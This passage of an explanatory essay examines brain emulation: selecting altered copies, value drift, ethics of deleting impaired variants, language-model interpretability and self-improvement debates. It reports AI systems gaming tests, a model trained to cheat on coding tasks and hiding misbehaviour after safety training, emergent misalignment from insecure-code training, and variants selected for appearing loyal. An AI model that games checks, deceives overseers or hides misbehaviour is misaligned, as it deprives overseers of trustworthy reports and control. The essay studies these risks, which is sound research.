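In the illustrative table, going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds 1.5 points and costs another $288 million. Testing in stages would be much cheaper. Operators would spend about $15 million if they gave all 1,000 variants an hour, the best 100 another five hours and the best ten another 40. A short first test would catch seizures and confusion, but operators might discard a variant whose advantage took longer to show.

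Testing ten generations of 100 variants takes as many resources as testing one generation of 1,000, and would gain 23 points instead of 3.8 if each generation gained as much as the first. That is unlikely, because m becomes more negative as the parent improves. Dailey and colleagues found that random alterations hardly changed the average score of a model that hadn't been trained for the task, but that alterations of the same size reliably did harm after 100 generations. Better emulations might offset this by designing better searches.

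Some abilities take far longer to test. An emulation can solve a logic puzzle in minutes and the answer is easy to check, but nobody can tell at once whether a manager hired the right person or a scientist chose a fruitful problem. Good judgement also shows only in the average result of many decisions. Measuring a manager's success rate to within about 5 percentage points would take nearly 400 decisions, or almost 40 subjective years at ten major decisions a year. Running the emulation faster would shorten the wait for operators, but the emulation would still have to live through those years, and some consequences depend on outside events that don't speed up.

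Simulated companies or research problems with known answers would give results sooner. But they would select for success in the simulation, and the most original scientist might do badly on problems other people had already solved. Mennen noticed that slow testing would at least give unaltered emulations a lot of subjective time to supervise the search.

### Gaming the test and value drift

A variant can score well because it is capable, because it got lucky, or because it exploited the test. Operators can rule out luck by testing the variant again, but a tendency to exploit tests would persist and could grow with each generation. An emulated person would also understand what a test was, and if low scorers faced deletion, even an honest person would have a strong reason to cheat.

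Some evidence suggests that averaging over variants makes gaming less likely. Qiu and colleagues rewarded language models only for giving short answers. Under reinforcement learning, some models began to produce short strings of nonsense unless they were penalized for moving too far from the original model. Models trained by random search didn't do this, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trick is harder to find by random search because it has to work for many slightly different variants. But this was one simple task, and it didn't involve deliberate deception.

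Selection can also change traits that no one is measuring. Breeders who chose individual hens for laying many eggs often got hens that attacked their cage-mates. William Muir (1996) instead selected whole families of hens that shared a cage, and annual deaths fell from 68% to 9% in two generations. An employer who selected emulations for individual output could similarly favour variants that took credit for their colleagues' work.

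Even a weak correlation between a value and test scores could change that value a lot over several generations. If honesty had a correlation of −0.1 with test scores among the variants, choosing the best of 1,000 would lower honesty by about 0.32 standard deviations per generation, or 3.2 after ten. With no correlation, honesty would still change by chance in each generation, and after ten generations it would typically have moved about 3.2 standard deviations in one direction or the other.

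Language models can lose skills in a similar way. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained models on arithmetic puzzles by random search and found that they got steadily worse at something they could already do. Their parameters had moved about 1,000 times as far as under a standard form of reinforcement learning. This fits the calculation by Dailey and colleagues, since movement that doesn't affect the tested skill may still affect others. However, in Qiu and colleagues' short-answer experiment, random search changed the models' answers less than reinforcement learning did. Parameters can evidently move a long way without much effect on some behaviour, so operators would have to check every skill and value they wanted to keep.

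Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests checking copies' loyalties with exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. These checks would probably catch many changes. But if operators chose variants partly by these tests, they would also be selecting for skill at appearing loyal. It would be safer to use some tests only to decide whether to stop the search.

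Mennen expected that selecting for intelligence without significant value drift would be very difficult. He proposed using few generations with long gaps between them, so that the improved emulations could work out how to reduce further drift. Competition could make it hard to go this slowly. Shulman warns that competitors may have to adopt an alteration that raises productivity to survive, even if it also raises the risk of insanity or changed values. Mennen therefore thought emulation would be safer under heavy regulation or a monopoly.

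### Making and ending impaired copies

If emulations are conscious, the search creates people, most of them worse off than the original, and whoever runs it has to decide what to do with them. In the illustrative example, about 840 of the 1,000 variants in a generation would have reduced ability. Most of those would be only slightly impaired, but some alterations could cause terror, pain or psychosis.

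Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for treating virtual animals. As BioEdge reports it, people should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. His example in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* is that pinching an emulated mouse's tail would be as cruel as pinching a real mouse's. For human emulations, the principle would rule out most experiments that no ethics committee would allow on a living person. Operators could start with emulated animals, but the principle protects those too, and an alteration that helped a mouse might not help a person.

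They could reduce the suffering by monitoring each variant and pausing it at the first sign of distress, though distress might be hard to recognise in a brain that no longer worked normally. They could also start with very small alterations, but this would make the search slower and more expensive.

Shulman calls the ability to delete failed experiments essential, because they would otherwise use computing power that new experiments need. But pausing a variant would free the same computing power. A saved emulation might take up 3.2 petabytes, which would cost about $32,000 to store if tape costs about $10 per terabyte. That is a tenth of the cost of testing it. Operators could therefore keep failed variants until somebody knew how to repair them, although a promise to restart them someday would be easy to break.

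Some people might not mind deletion. Shulman notes that on some views of personal identity, deleting a copy and replacing it with one saved the night before is like waking up with no memory of a night out. This comparison is most convincing for an identical copy that has lived for an hour, and less so for a variant that has lived for months or whose alterations have given it different wishes. The original's consent might not be enough, because the variant would be the one to suffer or die, and a badly impaired variant couldn't give meaningful consent of its own. Mennen adds that people willing to make many broken copies of themselves might be less cautious about changing their values.

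*Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations depends more on institutions than on individual ethics, and that several competing institutions would protect them better than one central authority. This conflicts with Mennen's preference for a monopoly. Central control could slow a race towards dangerous alterations, but it would leave mistreated emulations with nowhere else to go.

### Training one emulation well

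Many benefits of copying don't require altering the emulation. Shulman suggests saving an emulation regularly, finding the moment when it works best, and starting a fresh copy from that state for every short task. He thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For longer work, the emulation could first study the problem, and operators could save it again once it was well prepared.

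He also proposes giving thousands or millions of copies different kinds of teaching, then using the best performers as the starting point for the next round. The selection formula applies here too, but a bad course rarely does worse than waste a copy's time, so m would be close to zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the best of 1,000 would gain 6.8 points instead of 3.8. Differences in teaching might produce a smaller spread than differences in brain chemistry, which would reduce the gain.

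Training one emulation full-time for ten years, at 2,000 hours a year, would cost $160 million. That is half the price of one generation of the 40-hour tests, and every copy made from it afterward would have the training.

Choosing whom to scan would have an even larger effect, because IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points among people, compared with 3 among the variants in the example. On a test with the same error, the top scorer among 1,000 randomly chosen people would have a true ability about 48 points above average. Testing would take an afternoon per person and harm nobody. Operators would gain more by first selecting and training unaltered people, and would have reason to alter them only if they wanted abilities that no available person could reach.

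## Understanding an emulated brain well enough to redesign it

To give an emulation an ability that no available person has, its operators would probably have to redesign part of its brain. Testing altered copies is a poor way to find many changes that work only together, so the operators would need to know what that part does and how. They could record and alter every neuron and synapse in the model. Experiments on a computer chip and on artificial neural networks suggest that such access helps a great deal, but that researchers can have complete data on a system and still not understand how it works.

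### A chip that researchers could observe completely

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical one. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and built a simulation that tracks all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as its behaviours.

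An engineering student would explain the chip as parts within parts. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard analyses would lead anyone to this explanation.

| Method | Result | Why it fell short |
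| --- | --- | --- |
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and 385 stopped one or two | Transistors do general jobs such as adding, and none is specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong links for a few transistors | The five examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
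| Average the activity in each area | Rhythms much like a brain's | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Use one area's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences between areas | It missed others, such as the effect of the main register on the rest |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Matches with the chip's clock and its memory signals | The matches didn't explain how the chip processes information |

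The wiring diagram was good enough to simulate the chip perfectly, yet none of these analyses recovered the textbook explanation of how it works. An emulation's operators would face a similar problem, but a brain would be much harder to understand because it has hundreds of types of neuron and a good deal of randomness, while the chip is deterministic and has one kind of component.

The tests were fairly crude, however. Jonas and Kording point out that disabling transistors would have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, because starting a game uses many functions at once. The games themselves were software, so nobody could have found Donkey Kong by studying the transistors alone. A brain has no separate software, so its wiring should reveal more about what it does. Operators could also give an emulation tasks designed to isolate one ability, although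 even adding two numbers involves attention, memory and language.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats the chip study as evidence that neuroscience needs a formal definition of success. Under its proposed definition, anyone who has reverse engineered a circuit should be able to find a minimal set of changes that would make it behave in a chosen way. This is close to what a redesign requires, and more demanding than describing what the circuit does.

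Describing a part, predicting the effect of a change and designing a better part are separate achievements. A neuroscientist may know that a region stores plans without knowing what would happen if its synapses were 10% stronger. Prediction is also possible without much explanation. The hippocampal prostheses use models that predict which spikes a region should produce but don't explain why those spikes form a memory. Designing a better part requires choosing among changes that nobody has tried, and the rest of the brain has to be able to use the result.

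### How researchers read and edit artificial networks

Artificial neural networks are the closest test of whether full access to an emulated brain would be enough to understand it, because researchers can read and change every number in them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of these networks compute, and much of their work is now on language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list in dozens of successive layers. The final activation determines how likely each possible next token is.

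A single number in an activation rarely has one clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are particular combinations of the numbers. One common method is to train a second network to rewrite each activation h as

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where each d is a feature, each a is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The label is an interpretation, and it may miss part of what the feature does.

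To trace a circuit, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the largest contributions as a diagram. They then suppress a feature to check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this for a Claude model adding 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. Circuit tracing gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

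Steering means changing an activation while the model is running. Researchers might add a multiple of a feature,

h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength of the push, or they might remove one feature and put another in its place. If the output changes as expected, the feature probably helps to produce it and doesn't merely accompany it.

### A workspace inside a language model

The most ambitious result so far came from the AI company Anthropic in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation h would change the final activation for the same token and for later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 texts:

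J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J, then applies the model's usual last step. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output at some point. Averaging J over many texts removes effects peculiar to one text.

In a simple example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model had to state how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" partway through the layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China", and the model gave China's capital, language, continent and currency.

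These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and some abilities didn't depend on them. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it called the language French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest patterns throughout a text cut the model's multi-step reasoning almost to zero but left its fluency largely intact.

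If brains are organised similarly, operators might be able to change what an emulation deliberately thinks about without damaging its practised skills. Improving those skills would be a separate problem, because a mathematician's sense of which approach will work, or a surgeon's control of a scalpel, might depend mostly on processes that this kind of lens doesn't detect.

Gurnee and colleagues compare their patterns to the global workspace, an idea from a neuroscientific theory of conscious thought. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work separately, and the workspace is a small shared channel that makes selected information available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene,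 Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses published by Anthropic. They say that swapping one thought for another is an experiment neuroscientists can still only dream of. Researchers could run that experiment on an emulated human mind if they could find the thought to swap.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his commentary, he distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the lens firmly in the first group. It can show that a model is representing "spider" but not how the model got from webs to spiders. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives. He also thinks its errors matter more when researchers use it to change a model than when they only read from it, because an inaccurate edit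 also changes other things.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" but can't show how they relate. Some of its readings make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether the lens or their own interpretation is at fault. They haven't found what brings a concept into the workspace, and they can't reliably predict which tasks will use the workspace.

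By 2026, interpretability researchers could therefore describe many parts of a language model and predict the effect of changing some of them. Gurnee and colleagues also took a step towards design. They reasoned that if a model thinks with concepts it might put into words, then teaching it what to say about its conduct should change that conduct. They interrupted a model mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on model-written reflections that drew on ethical principles, not on how to do the tasks.

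On a test for fabricated information, training cut the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed 176 word patterns related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same edit made no difference to the untrained model. On a test for deception, training cut the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppressing similar patterns raised it only to 0.23, so part of that improvement must have come from something other than those patterns.

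These experiments are good evidence that understanding a network can suggest a useful change to it. But the researchers designed a lesson, and ordinary training found the changes to the network. The lesson made the model more honest without giving it any new reasoning ability. The equivalent for an emulation would be better teaching, with recordings to check that it had affected the right circuits. The experiments are not a precedent for designing a new reasoning circuit.

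### Edits that spread

Even a narrow change to a network can have broad effects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws. The models then also gave toxic or otherwise harmful answers to general questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

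The effect didn't appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so the flaws alone weren't enough to cause it. Perhaps training on insecure code without an educational purpose strengthened a general willingness to harm the user, because that one change would account for all the examples. The educational purpose may have prevented this by giving the model a harmless reason to write the same code. Similarly, an actor can rehearse a villain's lines for months without becoming villainous.

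Repairing such a change can be difficult. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks, which also led it to misbehave in other ways. Safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when carrying out coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens picked out words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the model's responses. It found almost none in a version without this training. This is encouraging for detecting side effects, but Gurnee and colleagues knew about the problem and counted words from a list they had prepared, whereas operators of an emulation might not know what to look for.

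Training usually adjusts numbers throughout a network, so unintended changes can occur in many places. Operators could confine an edit to one region of an emulation and freeze the synapses elsewhere. The other regions would still receive different signals from the edited one, and their synapses would start to adapt once unfrozen. A perfect description of the edited region wouldn't reveal these effects, so the operators would have to predict how the rest of the brain would respond, or test a copy on everything they cared about.

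### What would make a brain harder to understand

The methods that work on language models take advantage of features that brains lack. A language model is made of a few kinds of component, each repeated many times. Even a fly's brain has thousands of types of neuron, and researchers may have to study many of them separately.

A language model's parameters also stay fixed while people use it, so a diagram of its circuits remains correct. An emulation's synapses would change as it learned, so a diagram from last month might be wrong today. Operators could freeze the synapses during an experiment, but they would then be studying a brain that couldn't form lasting memories.

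The brain's loops are probably a bigger problem. A language model processes each token in one pass through its layers, so researchers can follow an effect from beginning to end. In a brain, signals return to the circuits they came from. The Jacobian lens relies on small changes having roughly proportional effects, which stops being true over many trips around a loop. A single thought can take much longer than 200 milliseconds, and if a small difference grew by 5% every millisecond, it would be about 130 times larger after 100 milliseconds and 17,000 times larger after 200.

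Researchers also learn a lot by comparing versions of a model saved during its training. Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of the cheating model and found that the signs of deception first appeared before it had practised any cheating. Researchers could not do this with an emulated person, because nobody would have saved copies of them at the age of two or twelve. The Jacobian lens also takes its labels from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers could measure how an emulation's neurons affect its speech, but people also think in images, sounds and movements.

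Brains may be easier to read than language models in one respect. A language model's workspace patterns overlap with everything else in the same units. Dehaene and Naccache think the brain probably has dedicated workspace cells, large neurons with long fibres that connect distant regions. If they are right, researchers could start by looking at those cells.

An emulation would be far easier to study than a living brain because researchers could record all of its activity and make identical copies, but the amount of data would be a problem. Storing one byte per neuron every 0.1 milliseconds would produce 860 terabytes per subjective second, not counting synapses. Researchers could keep only what they needed and rerun the emulation from a saved state to get the rest.

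Researchers would also have to choose their experiments carefully. Disabling each of 86 billion neurons in turn and giving the emulation a five-minute test each time would take about 7 billion subjective hours and cost around $57 trillion at $8,000 an hour. Doing the same for 3,000 cell types would take 250 hours and cost $2 million. That is cheap, but Jonas and Kording learned little about the chip from this kind of result. Researchers would learn more by forming a theory of what a circuit computes and choosing the changes that would best test it.

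### Whether emulation itself requires understanding

All this assumes that people could build an emulation before they understood the brain. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he contrasts two kinds of program. One is an enormous list of neurons with their properties and connections. The other resembles ordinary machine-learning software, with readable learning procedures and sensibly named variables, plus huge unreadable tables of numbers from a scan of one person's brain. He thinks only the second kind is likely to work.

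His examples show how hard it is to get the right behaviour by modelling cells. When a baby suckles, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes to release milk. Researchers knew which behaviour to explain and had unusually easy access to the cells, but still took about twenty years to build a model that reproduced it. The cells turned out to coordinate partly by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals. Someone who only needed the right behaviour could have programmed a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling.

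The behaviour of other cells depends on events from hours earlier. People and animals learn to avoid a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it, and a proposed mechanism involves chemical changes in neurons that last three to eight hours. Researchers who tracked those neurons for only a few seconds would find their behaviour baffling. Many receptors also start chains of reactions that can alter almost anything in a cell, including how its synapses learn.

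Byrnes's main point is that if an emulation behaves wrongly, modellers who know what each circuit is for can work out which missing detail matters, or substitute something simpler for it, while those who don't know can only keep adding details. He also argues that there can't be more than a few thousand functional parts to understand, because about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the brain and the rest of the body.

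Hanson takes the opposite view. In a passage Byrnes quotes, he argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the states that carry signals should be largely separate from everything else in the cell. He says artificial ears and eyes already work because of this separation. Hanson expects people to understand how individual brain cells handle signals within a thousand years, and thinks that would be enough to emulate a whole brain.

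Existing models give each of them some support. The Berkeley model of the fly brain predicted parts of the feeding circuit even though every neuron had the same generic settings, which suggests that some behaviour doesn't depend on all the chemistry. Modellers still can't reproduce all the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, which fits Byrnes's argument, though they also lack the data to set their models' parameters. Both examples concern simple behaviour over short periods. Byrnes's objections are stronger for emulations that have to learn and stay sane for years, because slow chemical changes then have time to matter.

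A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested avoiding the problem by training an artificial network to reproduce an animal's recorded behaviour. This might require little neuroscience, but the result could be a simulation rather than an emulation, and its designers would still have to understand how it worked before they could redesign it.

If Byrnes is right, the first working emulations would be less opaque than Hanson expects. Their makers would already know the brain's main learning procedures and could start changing them. This alarms Byrnes, who would prefer an unreadable program that runs a single kind and clever person and breaks when anyone alters it. He fears that somebody would use a readable program to train a new mind with ten times as many neurons in its cortex and replace its natural drives with a desire to raise a company's share price.

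Engineers could know these procedures, or the learning recipe that Smigrodzki described, and still not know how to edit an existing person, because that person's memories, beliefs and skills would be in the unreadable tables. For that, they would need methods like those researchers are developing for language models.

### Hanson's timing after ten years

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations within the next century or so, while brains are still poorly understood and other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. He based the AI estimate on past progress. Experienced researchers he asked typically said their own fields had come 5–10% of the way to human level in twenty years. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years in total.

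AI has moved much faster since then. By 2026 language models could write software and identify a protein's function from its sequence. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the best human team at robotics tasks that people had completed less than a year earlier. Anthropic was testing its own product, and there is no agreed way to measure where "halfway" is, but the researchers' answers now look like a poor basis for a forecast.

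Hanson's claim is about the state of AI when emulations arrive, so it could still turn out to be right. But scientists at the Allen Institute expected a human emulation to take a few more decades. AI will be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive only if it is less than halfway now and improves very little in the meantime, or if emulations arrive much sooner than those scientists expected, and neither seems likely.

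His assumption that brains will be poorly understood has held up better so far. It might not last if capable AI arrives before emulations, because AI systems could label circuits, propose theories and plan experiments on a scale that human neuroscientists can't match. Experiments on living tissue would still take time, but once an emulation existed, AI systems could experiment on it without that wait. An emulation might therefore be poorly understood at first and become much easier to redesign within a few years.

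Language models also support Hanson's more general idea that people can build a capable mind without knowing how it works. Their makers have kept improving them without understanding them, mostly by training new models with more computing power and better data. This method wouldn't work for an adult emulation, because training a new brain from scratch would produce a different person.

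## Whether improved emulations could keep improving themselves

An emulated neuroscientist could study the program that runs her own mind, and any improvement she found might help her find the next one. The optimistic argument goes like this:

1. People can copy and edit emulations.
2. Some emulations can do neuroscience, because people can scan neuroscientists.
3. An improved emulation would do neuroscience better than the original.
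4. So each improvement leads to another, and the gains compound.

The first two statements are safe to assume if emulation works at all, and the third is true of at least some improvements. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the researchers' ability to find them.

### What a digital mind could use

Sotala lists four groups of advantages that a mind running on a computer could have over a biological human, whether it started as an emulation or an artificial program. The last column of the table, which is not from his list, shows what operators could probably use while they still didn't understand how the emulated brain worked.

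| Group | Sotala's advantages | Usable with an opaque brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Faster thinking, more parallel processing, more memory | Faster thinking, as far as the hardware allows |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms, new mental modules, adjustable motivation | Small changes to parameters, fresh starts from a rested state |
| Cooperation | Copying, shared goals, fuller communication, transfer of skills | Copying, and cooperation between copies that still agree |
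| Freedom from human handicaps | Fewer biases due to limited computation, social motives or assuming that other minds are human | Whatever training can achieve |

Better algorithms can improve performance greatly. Sotala cites a production planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. But programmers made the gains from algorithms by replacing methods they understood, and nobody can yet do that with the methods a brain uses to plan.

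Sotala also discusses adding a module that perceives the structure of computer code as directly as the visual cortex perceives shapes. He points out that improving a module that designs other modules would have a disproportionate effect. This would be the strongest form of recursive improvement, but the first such module would require a redesign. Sotala accepts that most of the advantages on his list depend on how easily people can understand and modify a mind, and that doing so may be harder with emulations than with engineered minds.

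### Extendible methods

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) asks whether the method that produces a human-level mind is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve the method to produce more intelligent minds. Machine learning probably qualifies, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary reproduction doesn't, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children.

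Chalmers thinks brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either. Better scans and more accurate models would bring an emulation closer to the original person, but further accuracy would add nothing once it matched that person. He concludes that emulation alone wouldn't produce a mind more intelligent than any human, though it might help people find another method that would. For example, emulations might build a different kind of mind from scratch instead of improving their own.

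The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected in 2012 that no method is extendible if P ≠ NP. He defined an extendible method as one that keeps producing programs able to solve larger problems of a certain kind quickly. Answers to these problems are quick to check, but if P ≠ NP, no method can solve the problems quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe this conjecture, but nobody has proved it. Choosing items that fit in a knapsack and are worth at least a given amount is thought to be one such problem. Trying every combination takes twice as long for each extra item, so a mind 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more items in the same time.

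Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that this definition is much stricter than Chalmers's. They agreed that P probably doesn't equal NP, but argued that a program could vastly outperform humans without solving the hardest cases of every problem. This seems right. Engineers design good aircraft without finding the best possible one, and an emulation could likewise improve without finding the best possible brain. McDermott's objection does show that much more computation can produce very little progress on some problems, and finding a set of edits that only work in combination might be one of them.

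### The 2008 debate

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether AI might suddenly improve itself, or "go foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, with contributions from Shulman and the economist James Miller.

Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" describes a race between companies to build the first emulation. When a billion dollars buys a 1% chance of success, dozens of groups try. After one succeeds, its closest rival is probably no more than about a year behind. The companies then look for details they can leave out of the model without driving the emulation insane. Hanson expects this to make emulations several orders of magnitude cheaper, after which further savings become hard to find. Emulations develop better chips and emulation software, and the whole economy settles into faster growth. He also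 expects attempts to reorganise minds, but thinks this would be very hard, even for a much richer society.

Shulman replied in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" that the leading project could pull much further ahead. Suppose a few thousand engineers have made the first emulation that costs less to run than a skilled worker earns. The project can now copy its best engineers instead of hiring more. A government could give it a large share of the country's computers, which Shulman thinks would be enough to run millions of copies. If thousands of engineers were still making progress, millions of copies of the best ones should make much more.

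He described the process with three quantities. The stock of research, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design. The project has an amount of hardware h, and each unit of hardware runs e emulated researchers. The stock then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s),

where e rises as research accumulates. The table assumes that a project starts with as much accumulated research as its current workforce does in a year, and that efficiency keeps responding to research in the same way.

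| Effect on efficiency of doubling the stock of research | First doubling takes | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times as many researchers per unit | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months |
| 2 times | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 2.8 times | 7.0 months | 5.0 months | 3.5 months |

In Shulman's equation, increasing the hardware tenfold would only divide each of the times in the table by ten, though he argued that it could turn steady progress into an explosion. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how efficiency responds to research, which the equation doesn't specify. Even the tenfold speedup is optimistic, because a million researchers can't work on a discovery until they have made the ones it depends on.

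His starting point is also a long way off. At the earlier estimate of $8,000 per subjective hour, a million emulated researchers working 2,000 hours a year would cost $16 trillion a year. At $100 an hour, they would cost $200 billion a year, which a large state could afford. The cost would have to fall 80-fold before emulations could compete with well-paid human researchers, and people would have to do most of the work of reducing it.

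Much of the debate was about who would get ahead. Yudkowsky argued that the company with the cheapest emulations would also get the cheapest research. Hanson answered that this ignored opportunity cost. If an emulation costs $20 an hour to run and rents for $100, a company that uses it for research gives up $80 of profit, so the research costs it $100, the same as it would cost a rival that rented one. Shulman replied that the leader might refuse to rent out its emulations, to avoid revealing how they worked, and rivals would then have to use human researchers. Hanson's answer is convincing once there is an open market, but Shulman's is more convincing until then. Their disagreement has little bearing on how good an emulated mind could become.

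Hanson cited Doug Engelbart's team as a warning about groups that improve their own tools. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools, and by 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But the tools didn't make the team extraordinarily productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this happened because a good tool takes thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users. Emulation could supply a large workforce, but a million copies of a few engineers wouldn't have the variety of that community.

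### More emulations or better ones

Shulman expected research to improve both the number of emulated researchers a computer can run and how well each one thinks, but the e in his equation measures only the number. Once the program leaves out everything that doesn't affect the emulation's thinking, any further gain in efficiency from software has to come from changing how the brain itself computes.

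Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in a comment on Hanson's post. He described emulations as people in silicon instead of carbon, and Hanson's future as "just more of the same but faster". But he doubted that anyone could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without understanding them, and argued that whoever could do it safely could also make them smarter. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably model far more detail than necessary. That is a good answer if the savings come from leaving out chemistry that has no effect on thinking, because a company might find those savings by trial and error without knowing how to improve a chain of reasoning.

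The number of emulations can still affect how much people spend on improving each one. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) notes that paying $1 million to improve every process by 1% is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a 1% improvement to an emulation with a million working copies would be worth about as much as 10,000 extra copies. At $100 an hour and 2,000 hours a year per copy, that is $2 billion a year. A large population of emulations would therefore justify expensive research into small improvements, but it wouldn't make the improvements larger.

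### The speed explosion

Emulations might also speed themselves up by designing faster computers. Chalmers traces this idea, called the speed explosion, to an article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose a team of emulations starts at human speed and takes two subjective years to design a computer that runs them twice as fast. The next doubling takes one outside year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total wait is

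2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time the speed would in theory be infinite. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop it well before that.

Manufacturing would probably slow it down much sooner, as Sotala points out. If factories need a year to build each new computer, however fast its designers think, the first three doublings take 3, 2 and 1.5 years, and later ones take just over a year. Ten doublings take 14 years instead of four. The emulations would still end up about 1,000 times faster, but by then the factories would be limiting them to about one doubling a year.

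Assuming one doubling every two years is also too optimistic for emulations, because their speed depends on the bandwidth between chips, which takes about four years to double. Yudkowsky no longer gives the speed explosion much weight. He expects a self-improving AI to spread onto existing computers and improve its algorithms, because waiting for new chips would take too long. An emulation could spread the same way, but improving its algorithms would be much harder.

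### How the gains would add up

Suppose the first improvement raises an emulation's research ability by 10 points, and each later one adds a fixed fraction r of the one before. The total is

10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10 / (1 − r)

if r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

| r | After 3 improvements | After 10 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 17.5 points | 20 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 21.9 | 32 | 33 |
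| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | None |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159 | None |

It would be hard to tell from the first few improvements which row applied. After three, the results for r = 0.9 and r = 1 differ by only 2.9 points, which could easily be less than the tests' measurement error.

Improved researchers get more done, which raises r, but they have already used the easiest improvements, which lowers it. If each improvement made researchers 20% more productive, but the next one was worth only 60% as much for the same amount of work, r would be 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. In practice, r would keep falling, because smaller improvements would presumably add less than 20% to productivity.

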